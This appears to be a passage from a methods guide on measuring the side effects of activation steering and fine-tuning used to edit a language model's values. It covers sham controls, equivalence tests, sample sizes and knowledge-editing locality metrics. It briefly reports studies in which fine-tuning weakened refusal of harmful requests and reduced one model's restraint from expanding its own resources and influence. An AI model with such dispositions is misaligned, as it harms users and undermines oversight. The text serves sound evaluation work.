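p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 20 sham edits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 sham edits. Running that many takes little compute with steering but a lot with fine-tuning, where each one requires another training run.

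Equal length is not the only way to match a sham to an edit, and it may not be the best. A model's output is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two vectors of the same length can disturb it by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disturbance itself. They measure how far each vector shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small push of strength c along direction v, this is approximately

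KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. They adjust c for every sham until its KL divergence is close to that of the real vector. The sham is then about as disruptive as the edit on unrelated text, and the remaining question is whether the edit directs that disruption at the target. An evaluator who matches in this way can't also claim that the edit disturbs the model less than a sham would, because the matching has made the two equal.

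Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the real vector. A stricter control is a label-shuffled vector, made by swapping the positive and negative example in about half of the training pairs and then building the vector as usual. Luo and colleagues tested 320 controls of each kind against a vector that reduces sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. Four label-shuffled vectors matched the real vector's effect, and no random direction did.

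Those four shams pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Shuffling the labels makes the positive and negative examples mostly cancel, which leaves a short vector. Rescaling it to full strength then magnifies any part of the original direction that remains. A quarter of the label-shuffled shams had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and using more training pairs would not reliably reduce the overlap. An edit that fails to beat such shams may therefore have been compared with weaker versions of itself. Luo and colleagues kept their original verdict that the vector had not passed this test, and they recommend publishing the cosines next to the result.

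In Raj's experiment, label-shuffled directions were also harder to beat than random ones. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 random directions at 105 of 109 steering settings, but beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 label-shuffled directions at only 79.

A third kind of sham is a vector built for another purpose. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector meant to make a Llama model perform a certain task had an effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, however, the intended vector scored 0.54 and three structured comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored only 0.18, so the effect would have looked specific if that had been the only control. For a Conformity edit, vectors for honesty or terseness would be sensible shams.

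Reversing the vector is a useful extra check. Luo and colleagues' vector moved its target by 4.23, and the reversed vector moved the same target by −3.90. These opposite shifts are hard to explain as general damage to the model.

### Sham edits for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model even if the data contain no new values. For example, training on thousands of survey questions answered with a single digit might make a model terser. Nie and colleagues accounted for such effects with a control copy, trained on the same questions with unchanged ratings. They compared each edited model's Reddit verdicts with this copy's instead of the original model's, so the difference reflects the changed ratings rather than the extra training.

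The evaluator should compare the edited model with both the sham and the original and report both results, because the sham is needed to show what caused a change and the original to show how much the finished model changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal of harmful requests falls by 0.30 after the edit and by 0.25 after the sham. Lowering Conformity then accounts for only 0.05 of the fall, and the training procedure accounts for the rest. The 0.05 is the relevant figure for studying how values are connected, but users of the edited model still experience the full 0.30 fall.

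A test can also be too strict, which an evaluator can check by running it on a real edit that ought to pass. Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed in both models they tried. If even an obvious, strong edit like this fails, the evaluator has too little data or has set the thresholds badly.

### A prompt as a baseline

Another comparison is to prompt the model for the trait directly, such as by telling it to give little weight to rules and majority opinion. Unlike a sham, this prompt has the intended content, so it shows how much disruption the change requires. If the prompt lowers Conformity as much as steering does but leaves honesty unchanged, then the steering caused the loss of honesty, and lowering Conformity did not require it.

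Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made this comparison for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. They steered towards concepts, not values, and averaged the losses on eleven measures of language quality, ability, safety and reliability. Every activation steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused larger average losses. This result depends partly on weighting the eleven measures equally, and the methods ranked differently on different measures. An advantage of steering is that a developer can increase its strength until the model expresses the concept more strongly than it did with the prompt.

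### Comparing edits at the same target change

A weak edit usually has small side effects, so comparing two edits at the strengths their developers chose can make the weaker one look better. Results from Yang and colleagues for the smaller Gemma model show this problem. Each method runs at the strength that scored best on a combined measure, and both scores are on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance to the request |
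|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A-PSR (a learned, adaptive form of steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 |

The difference-of-means vector caused a smaller loss than A-PSR, but it achieved less than a quarter of the gain, and its loss per unit of gain was more than twice as large. Yang and colleagues therefore plot each method's effect on the target against its side effects, and compare the resulting curves instead of single points.

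An evaluator can do the same by running each edit at several strengths and comparing their side effects at a fixed target change, such as −0.7 on judged answers. Edit A already produces that change. Edit B produces −0.8, so its developer would have to weaken it by about an eighth. If all its effects shrank in proportion, its mean non-target change would fall from 0.50 to about 0.44, still more than four times Edit A's.

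Proportional shrinking is an assumption, which the evaluator should check by running the weaker edit. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved measures that stronger ones damaged. Before seeing the results, the evaluator also has to choose how to define equal change. Edits that match on ratings may differ on actions, and a developer who could choose afterwards would pick whichever match made the edit look most selective.

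## Deciding how small a change counts as none

In the invented Edit A, refusal of harmful requests fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to +0.11. The fall is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. This doesn't show that refusal was unchanged, because the interval also includes a fall of 0.2, which the developer might well care about. If a non-significant result counted as showing no change, developers could get one more easily by testing fewer prompts, since that widens the interval.

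Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a survey of one psychology journal in which about 38% of the articles with non-significant results concluded that there was no effect. Very large studies have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, has over eleven thousand paired trials and points out that effects far too small to matter would be significant at that size.

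### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the evaluator fixes a margin Δ, the largest change that will count as none, and assumes that the trait changed by at least Δ unless the data show otherwise. An ordinary significance test instead assumes no change. The evaluator then runs two tests, each at the 5% level. The first checks whether the data reject a true change of −Δ or lower, and the second does the same for +Δ or higher. If both are rejected, the evaluator concludes that the true change is within the margin.

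An easier way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. A 90% interval leaves 5% in each tail, and the true change can't be beyond both limits at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%. For Edit A, the 90% interval for refusal is −0.18 to +0.08, which passes if Δ is 0.2 but fails if Δ is 0.15.

Combining this with an ordinary significance test can give several results. The example below uses invented changes on a four-point scale and a margin of 0.1.

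| Change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.03 | No meaningful change |
| −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | A real change, but too small to count |
| −0.25 | −0.32 to −0.18 | A real change that exceeds the margin |
| −0.08 | −0.20 to +0.04 | Undecided |

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how the software wrapped around six models affects their scores on safety benchmarks. Two of the three designs lowered the pooled score by 0.8 percentage points. This drop was statistically significant but too small to count, because it was inside a 2-point margin that Gringras had registered beforehand. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, reports one confirmed null, using a margin of 4.5 points set in advance. It lists another result as unresolved because the data could only rule out effects larger than 15.2 points.

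The standard procedure does not test whether a change exceeds the margin. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which checks simultaneously whether an effect lies below, within or above the margin, with no loss of power.

For the traits in the safety tier, the prediction was "no worsening", so they need only one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. A trait passes if the lower end of its interval is above −Δ, however much the trait improved.

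### Where a margin can come from

The best basis for a margin is the harm it would allow once the model is deployed. If a model receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points on refusal allows up to 200 more harmful answers a month, and a developer can decide whether that is tolerable. This works for refusals and false statements because people can count them, but it's much harder to say what harm follows from a drop of 0.1 in a model's Tradition score.

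For such traits, ordinary variation is a reasonable substitute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) studies techniques that make models cheaper to run. Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice on every prompt, so any average difference between the two samples had to be noise. Before the main run, Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, because that was the resolution of the pilot tests and smaller than any effect the LLM judge had flagged as noticeable.

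An evaluator could also allow for the variation between training runs, or between successive versions of a model. Allowing for variation between versions is the most lenient choice and the hardest to defend, since an update may itself have done damage. Small changes can add up, too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that its bounds for a single test do not limit the change that slowly accumulates over repeated rounds, and the same applies to a model that a developer edits ten times.

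The third candidate for the margin is the measure's noise floor. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) accepts a known noise floor as more defensible than a round number, and Lakens suggests that researchers with no better criterion use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. But the worst measure then gets the widest margin. It seems better to base the margin on harm and use the noise floor to check whether the study is precise enough to test against it. If it isn't, the evaluator needs more prompts or a better measure, and the result is undecided until then.

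Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, whatever they base it on. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance. An evaluator who forgot to set a margin can still report the smallest one that the data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible.

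Margins should be in raw units where possible. Lakens notes that the same standardised margin corresponds to different raw margins when the spread of scores differs between studies.

### How many prompts a margin requires

Suppose an evaluator scores the model's response to each prompt on a four-point scale, before and after an edit, and the score changes have a standard deviation σ of 0.6. With n prompts, the standard error of the average change is σ/√n.

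The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. To fit inside the margin, the estimate must be no further from zero than Δ minus 1.645 standard errors. If the edit truly had no effect, the estimate will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. An 80% chance of passing therefore requires

Δ = (1.645 + 1.282) × σ/√n

Solving for n with a margin of 0.1 gives

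n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ²/Δ²
n = 8.57 × 0.36/0.01 ≈ 308

So the evaluator needs about 310 prompts. The general formula, which follows from the one Lakens gives for two groups, is

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² × σ²/Δ²

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, α is the error rate and β is the chance of failing a trait that did not move. The formula halves β because the estimate can miss on either side. It is easy to forget this and use 0.84 in place of 1.282, which gives only 223 prompts and a 60% chance of passing. Singh's tables of required sample sizes contain this error, so their figures need to rise by about 39%.

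Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples the number of prompts needed, to about 1,230. The formula also assumes a true change of exactly zero, which is optimistic. If the trait really fell by 0.03, well inside the margin of 0.1, an 80% chance of passing would require about 455 prompts.

Measures scored as yes or no can require more prompts. Their standard deviation is roughly the square root of the share of prompts on which the two models disagree. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found a median disagreement of 12%. If an edit caused that much disagreement, showing that refusal stayed within 2 points would take 8.57 × 0.12/0.02², or about 2,570 prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 35 harmful requests to test whether fine-tuning had weakened refusal, and calculated that this set could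 reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

### Testing thirty traits together

An edit can be called selective only if every non-target trait passes. With 310 prompts, each unchanged trait has an 80% chance of passing. If there are 30 such traits and their errors are independent, even a perfectly selective edit has only a 0.8³⁰ chance, or about one in 800, of passing on all of them.

To pass all 30 with 80% probability, each trait needs a chance of 0.8^(1/30) = 0.9926. That leaves a failure rate of 0.0074, or 0.0037 on each side, and the matching normal quantile is 2.678. Then

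n = (1.645 + 2.678)² × 0.36/0.01 ≈ 673

About 670 prompts are therefore enough for 30 traits, only a little more than twice the number needed for one. Somewhat fewer are needed if the errors are correlated, as they probably are when a judge scores the same answers for every trait.

The 5% error rate does not need a correction here, despite the earlier warning about false alarms among 40 traits. The claim that all 30 traits stayed within their margins is false if even one trait moved outside its margin. That trait has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, and the claim is accepted only if every trait passes, so the chance of wrongly accepting the claim is also at most 5%.

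A search for side effects does need a correction for those false alarms. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers two standard corrections and applies them to every comparison, not just those a user might want to report. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. With 30 traits, both require the strongest effect, taken alone, to have a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017.

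This strictness is appropriate for a list of discoveries, but it can hide an edit's side effects. If refusal fell with p = 0.01 and no other trait had a smaller p-value, Holm's method would not flag the drop. A developer who then reported "no significant side effects after correction" would be dismissing a probable loss of safety on the basis of a correction meant to prevent false alarms.

Equivalence claims need a correction for multiple testing when the evaluator makes them separately, such as by naming whichever traits passed. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, makes five such claims and splits the 5% error rate among them, so it uses 98% intervals instead of 90% ones.

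### Repeated answers are not new prompts

The n in these formulas counts prompts, because several answers to one prompt, or to paraphrases of it, are not independent cases. If each prompt supplies m results that correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 310 results come from 31 prompts with ten answers each, and changes on the same prompt correlate at 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the results give about as much information as 84 independent ones. The 90% interval then extends 0.108 on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside a margin of 0.1 even if the measured change is zero. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would calculate 0.056 on either side and might declare equivalence.

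Kaplan's study of drift used six paraphrases of most questions, and clustering multiplied the variance by up to three. To account for this, Kaplan resampled whole questions when computing intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both clustering and pairing. A simpler method is to average the changes within each prompt and treat each prompt as one observation, which works well when every prompt has the same number of answers.

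For Kaplan, writing more questions was a better use of money than improving the classifier that scored the answers. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

### Measures that cannot register a change

A measure that scored answers at random would pass any equivalence test, given enough prompts. Less extreme versions of this problem are common. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and used a classifier to count harmful answers. When Kaplan checked it on answers of known quality, it labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. With a classifier like this,

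measured change = true change × (share of harmful answers caught + share of safe answers recognised − 1)

Here the factor is 0.77, so a true rise of 2.5 points in harmful answers would appear as 1.9 points, inside a margin of 2. The evaluator should shrink the margin by the same factor, to 1.54 points, which raises the required number of prompts by about 69%.

Random error in the scores does not shrink the raw change on average, but it does shrink the standardised one, because it inflates the standard deviation:

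measured d = true d × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.5, a true standardized effect of 0.28 appears as 0.20. This is another reason to set margins in raw units, where noise widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass.

A test can also miss a change when the model already scores near the top of the scale. In Kaplan's drift study, a judge gave the top score of 7 to 97% of the answers from a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. A model could become somewhat less inclined to behave well and still get the top score on nearly every question. Kaplan recommends using questions on which the model does not start at either end of the scale.

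The best protection against an insensitive measure is a positive control, a known change that the measure should detect. Kaplan trained models on data with a fixed share of harmful advice and checked that the scores fell. For a Conformity edit, the evaluator could steer the model towards dishonesty and confirm that the honesty score drops. If it doesn't, an unchanged honesty score after the real edit is not evidence that the edit was selective.

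### Averages that hide opposite shifts

Gringras's pooled results looked reassuring for two of the three software designs, but individual models could behave very differently. Under the third design, one model's score on a sycophancy benchmark worsened by 16.8 points and another's improved by 18.8. Changes can also cancel out across contexts within one model. If an edit made a model more honest in essays but less honest in coding tasks, the average change could be small enough to pass.

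Averaging over traits can also hide a change, as with Edit C. In a preliminary run with a model trained on harmful advice, Kaplan found no detectable change in the average across seven dimensions of behaviour. But the score for one of them, declining to expand its own resources and influence, had fallen by about 18 points.

Singh measured how many individual results can change when net accuracy changes little. In the comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the share of test items whose result changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with no net change, the two models answered different sets of items correctly. Not all of these differences are evidence of harm, because two runs of the same model can also differ. In Kaplan's study of more efficient inference, two samples from the unmodified model agreed on only 31 of 40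 difficult problems. The evaluator should therefore compare the disagreement between the original and the edited model with the disagreement between two runs of the original.

A test can catch opposite shifts by requiring equivalence in each important context, with enough prompts in each. Settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering, also count as contexts. One of Kaplan's models, trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, stayed within 3 points of its control on the measure of self-interest when it reasoned before answering, but scored 30 points lower than the control with reasoning switched off.

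### Thresholds in recent steering studies

Studies of activation steering have mostly set their thresholds by noise or convention. Ong and colleagues calculated that their design could detect changes of about 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale. They derived this limit from the scatter of their measurements, so it does not indicate how large a change would be harmful. They also treated every effect that failed the corrected significance test as zero. This is convenient for mapping side effects, but a zero in their matrix may be a change of 0.08 that was too small to detect. They tested for equivalence only once, on a correlation, and acknowledged that the sample was too small to establish it.

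In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) called two steering vectors behaviourally equivalent when their effects differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a threshold they took from Cohen's convention for a negligible effect. They compared the estimated differences with this threshold but did not test whether the intervals around them lay inside it. Some of the estimates exceeded it, reaching about 0.7 in one experiment. An equivalence test with this margin needs 429 observations per group by Lakens's calculation, or fewer with paired data, and their main experiment used 100 prompts.

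*PRISM* used a margin of 7 percentage points to compare two estimates of an intervention's effect. A reviewer suggested the figure after the main results were known, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had shown a difference of that size to be negligible. Raj's one-point limit on ability loss, which applied to a confidence interval, came closer to a non-inferiority test.

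## Using the locality metrics of knowledge editing

Researchers who edit facts have long measured unwanted changes, usually under the name of locality. Their metrics are ready to use and easy to run, but some work poorly even for facts, and others are hard to apply to value edits because they rely on a single right answer or a clear boundary around the edit, which values lack.

### How researchers score an edited fact

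*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers usually score such an edit in three ways.

Success, also called reliability or efficacy, measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" The strict version requires the new answer to be the model's most probable answer. *HiEdit* (2026) uses a looser version on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, and requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one.

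Generalisation is whether the model also gives the new answer to a rephrased question, such as "Who employs Watts Humphrey?" Wang and colleagues expect an edit about a country's president to also change the answer to a question about its head of government.

Locality is whether an edited model still answers unrelated questions as it did before the edit. For example, a model that gave Paris as the capital of France should still do so after an edit about something else (*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, 2026). Most papers use "specificity" to mean locality, but *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean success, so it's worth checking the definition before comparing numbers.

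A locality score means little without the scores for whether the edit worked and whether it generalized to other wordings. An edit that did nothing would have perfect locality, and an edit that changed the answer to only one exact wording of a question would score almost as high.

### Five ways to score locality

The oldest approach is **accuracy on unrelated questions**. For example, the evaluator asks the model who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge* and checks its answer against the reference, "Hugo Weaving". The strict version requires exactly that string. The lenient version, token accuracy, gives the model the correct answer one token at a time and measures how often its top prediction matches the next token. Suppose each name is one token and the model would have begun its answer with "The actor". It misses "Hugo", but may well predict "Weaving" once given "Hugo". In that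 case, it scores 0 on the strict version and 50% on the lenient one.

Some researchers replace the reference with the original model's output. *KLOD* (2026) and *HoReN* (2026) measure the share of tokens on which the original and edited models agree. If the original model wrongly named another actor, the edited model passes by naming that same actor.

**Preference for the old answer on neighbouring subjects** is the usual locality metric for CounterFact. Suppose an edit changes the employer of someone who works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and a man called Mike also works there. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the old and new employers as answers to "Where does Mike work?", and the edit passes if the old one is still more probable. An edit can therefore pass even when the right answer has lost most of its probability, for example if it falls from 0.60 to 0.10 while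 the new answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

**Divergence** compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the edit. The usual choice is the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(t) × ln[p(t) / p\*(t)]

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, p\*(t) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the edit and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after it, then D = 0.085. The most probable token is the same, so an accuracy metric would show no change.

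**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k most likely next tokens that are still among the k most likely after the edit. If the top five were "Paris", "Lyon", "France", "the" and "a", and the edit replaces "Lyon" with "Rome" in that list, the overlap is 80% for k = 5 and 100% for k = 1.

**General benchmarks** test whether the edit damaged the model's abilities. *KLOD* averages scores on five of them, which cover school mathematics, exam questions, open questions, sentiment and translation. A large loss on one benchmark can go unnoticed in this average, just as a large change in one trait can go unnoticed in an average over traits.

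An overall score that combines locality with other measures can hide poor locality in the same way. *HoReN* also reports such a score, the geometric mean of success, generalisation and locality. An edit with perfect success and generalisation that changed 27% of the tokens in unrelated answers would score (1 × 1 × 0.73)^(1/3) = 0.90.

### Tests that exposed the early metrics

Asking neighbouring questions on their own turned out to be too easy a test of locality. In 2023, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put a statement of the edit before each neighbouring question. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model might still place another Paris landmark correctly when asked directly, but place it in Rome after reading "The Louvre is in Rome". Methods that had looked highly local did much worse on this test. They also proposed a locality metric based on KL divergence.

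Another criticism was that locality tests reward a model for staying the same even where it ought to change. If an edit gives someone a new mother, that person's maternal grandmother should change too, but a locality test that listed the grandmother among its unrelated questions would mark the correct answer as a failure. Roi Cohen and colleagues called the changes that follow from an edit ripple effects and, also in 2023, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test for them. The editing methods they tried failed to make consistent changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt did best.

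Later work on ripple effects has begun to compare the model before and after an edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds divergence and top-k overlap to the usual locality score because that score may miss gradual changes. It uses these measures on 200 edits from each of two datasets. But in November 2026, Liang and colleagues still measured locality as the accuracy of the model's top prediction on unrelated prompts.

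### What happens when preservation is weakened on purpose

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the older metrics. They first checked whether the reference answers describe what a model knows. They sampled 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used dataset of factual questions, and had a second language model judge whether the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answers. Llama agreed on only about 33% of the questions. On the rest, a locality test checks whether the edit preserved an answer that the model did not give before the edit.

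Exact matching was nearly useless on this dataset because Llama's answer matched the reference string only 0.5% of the time even when the two agreed. Token accuracy, by contrast, also gave credit when Llama disagreed with the reference. It was 40.6% on the questions where Llama agreed and 37.6% on those where it did not, so it mostly measured how easily an answer's later words could be guessed from its earlier ones. Neighbour preference, tested on a version of CounterFact, was 97.6% where Llama agreed with the reference and still 81.2% where it did not.

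They then damaged the model by known degrees. MEMIT, a standard method for editing many facts together, minimises

error on the new facts + λ × change in the response to other inputs

A smaller λ therefore lets the edit disturb more of the model. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits jointly at each of five values of λ. The results below are for Llama on CounterFact.

| λ | Divergence | Top-1 overlap | Neighbour preference | Exact accuracy |
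|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 100% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4% | 89.7% | 22.2% |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5% | 89.2% | 23.8% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 0.431 | 76.8% | 87.7% | 23.4% |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3% | 87.2% | 23.1% |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1% | 87.1% | 23.0% |

At the weakest setting, the edit changed the most likely next token on about a quarter of the questions. Divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552, but neighbour preference fell by only 2.6 points. On ZsRE, token accuracy rose from 39.4% at the strongest setting to 42.9% at the weakest, while divergence rose from 0.046 to 1.032. An evaluator relying on token accuracy would have concluded that the more damaging edit preserved more.

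Neighbour preference put the five edited models in the right order, but its range was so small that the differences would be hard to detect in a smaller study. It was more sensitive in the other two models, falling from 85.5% to 68.5% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.8% to 68.4% in GPT-2 XL between the strongest and weakest settings.

The last experiment compared ten editing methods on both datasets. If a metric measures a real property of a method, the two datasets should produce similar rankings. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 for the answer-based metrics, 0.82 for the before-and-after ones, and 0.93 for success and generalisation. The pattern for the answer-based and before-and-after metrics was similar in the other two models, at 0.11 and 0.62 for GPT-2 XL and −0.18 and 0.72 for Qwen.

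This comparison is somewhat unfair to the answer-based metrics. ZsRE has no paired wrong answers, so one of the two figures behind the 0.10 compares neighbour preference on CounterFact with token accuracy on ZsRE, which might well lower the agreement. Exact accuracy is measured the same way on both datasets, and its agreement between them was still only 0.28.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. They measured the distribution only at the last token of the question, so their metrics reflect only the first token of the answer. They also used λ to measure preservation, although it only indirectly determines how much the model keeps.

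Their results for the WISE method suggest that the first limit matters. On CounterFact, WISE had the lowest divergence of the ten methods, at 0.09, and left the most likely token unchanged on 97.7% of questions. Yet its neighbour preference was the second worst, at 83.4%. Neighbour preference may be wrong here, or WISE may have changed later words in the answers, which divergence at the first token does not measure. Divergence can also exaggerate a change, since a model that switches from "MIT" to the full name has a different first token but the same knowledge.

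### How editors of personality and ethics scored locality

Several groups have applied editing methods to personality or moral judgement. They disagree about what should stay the same.

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines locality by topic. An edit might make a model express neurotic opinions about the band Coldplay without changing its opinions of anything else. The paper's locality score, drawdown, uses the likelihood of prewritten text to measure damage on other topics. Drawdown doesn't cover other traits, so it would not change if the model also became less agreeable about Coldplay.

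Drawdown could also be low when an edit broke the model. The editing method SERAC had the lowest drawdown in all three models it was tested in, but the edited models could not write fluent text. In Llama 2 7B, SERAC's drawdown was 0.22, while putting worked examples in the prompt had a drawdown of 14.11, even though it produced the target personality in 72% of answers. Mao and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based scores may be unreliable for edits meant to change what a model writes.

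In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) treated a single moral judgement as the intended change. One of their edits makes a model associate cheating on an exam with creativity instead of dishonesty. For each edit, they wrote ten neighbouring scenarios in which the original judgement should still apply. They first counted how often the edited and original models gave the same output, but the score was identical in every comparison, so it could not distinguish between methods. They replaced it with the absolute change in the probability of the judgement. The average change across all edits was below 0.003 for each of the five methods, which were tested mostly on GPT-2 XL.

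Ripa and Davies call their locality test limited, and there are two reasons not to be reassured by such small numbers. First, an absolute change is bound to be small if the word was improbable to begin with. If the probability of "dishonesty" fell from 0.002 to 0.0001, the score would be only 0.0019, even though the model would have lost 95% of the association. Second, some of the edits were too narrow to disturb anything else. One method, ROME, almost always produced the new judgement for the original wording, but succeeded only 27% of the time when Ripa and Davies reworded the action.

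*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan et al., 2025) reports the opposite result. Huang and colleagues edited a model's behaviour or judgement in one scenario, then measured its moral accuracy, the share of correct answers, on datasets of other scenarios. A single edit could raise or lower moral accuracy on many of these datasets. The two findings are compatible. A small change in the probability of one word on ten similar prompts does not rule out a shift in choices elsewhere, and Huang and colleagues mostly tested newer models.

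Huang and colleagues present the wider shift as a capability of editing, although their formal objective requires the model to behave exactly as before on every input outside the edit. Whether the shift counts as good generalisation or poor locality depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who wanted to change one decision about one scenario would consider it an off-target effect, while one who wanted to make the model more honest would consider a change in many scenarios a success.

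Other work mainly measures the target trait. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) prompts a model for one personality, tries to edit it into another, and reports how often the edit overrides the prompt and how much the target personality's adjective ratings change. Liang and colleagues report locality for their factual datasets, but only a single accuracy score for the personality task in their longest sequence of edits.

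The closest match to a value edit's needs comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. They steered towards each of Schwartz's ten values and scored all ten before and after, with 100 open-ended questions per value and an LLM judge. They call a rise in a non-target value leakage, and divide it by the rise that the same method achieves when it targets that value:

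leakage ratio = max(rise in value j when steering towards value i, 0) / rise in value j when steering towards value j

If steering towards Achievement raises Power by 20 points, and steering towards Power raises it by 40, the ratio is 0.5. The average ratio was 0.673 for ConVA, an earlier method that adds a vector to the activations, and 0.402 for NeVA, the paper's own method, which adjusts a small set of neurons.

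This metric has two problems that need fixing before an evaluator uses it to measure selectivity. It ignores decreases, so an edit that lowered honesty and Benevolence would score zero leakage. An edit meant to lower Conformity could therefore weaken many other traits without the metric detecting it. The denominator also favors methods with larger effects. In one reported setting, ConVA raised Achievement from 6% to 28%, and NeVA raised it to 52%. A 10-point leak into Achievement would therefore count as 10/22 = 0.45 for ConVA but 10/46 = 0.22 for NeVA. NeVA had the larger effect on all ten target values, so its lower average may come partly from the division. Reporting the raw changes with their signs avoids both problems.

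### Which metrics carry over to values

Unlike an edit to a fact, a value edit has no clear boundary between the prompts it should affect and those it should not. Most of an evaluator's prompts should come from the grey area between the two, such as requests for advice about correcting one's boss in public, because a model can become much less honest and still correctly name the capital of France. The four tiers of traits proposed earlier serve as a boundary, provided the evaluator assigns every prompt to a tier before the edit.

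**Accuracy against a reference** makes little sense for values, because a question such as whether to report a colleague's small lie has several defensible answers. Agreement with the original model is more useful. On forced choices, the evaluator can count how often the edited model picks a different option from the original, again using the disagreement between two runs of the original as the baseline. The options it switches to show the direction of the change.

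**Neighbour preference** can work if the evaluator replaces the pass mark with a measure of degree. Take a prompt about a friend's secret with two written answers, one that keeps the secret and one that reveals it. Suppose the edit lowers the probability of keeping the secret, as a share of the two answers' combined probability, from 0.95 to 0.70. The old test records a pass both times, but the log-odds fall substantially, from ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Subtracting the log-odds before the edit from those after it also cancels any fixed advantage of a shorter or more fluent answer. The evaluator should still vary the wording of both answers, since Gao and colleagues found steering vectors that mostly pushed the model towards a letter instead of the label it stood for.

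**Divergence** needs no right answer, which makes it the most natural metric to borrow. The single-token version is inadequate, however, because a model can begin with the same "I would" and then give opposite advice. The remedy is to sample answers from the original model, run both models over them, and add up the divergence at every token:

D(whole answer) = average over sampled answers of Σ KL(original ‖ edited) at each token

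If each token of a 200-token answer contributes 0.01, the total is 2, although the reading at the first token is only 0.01.

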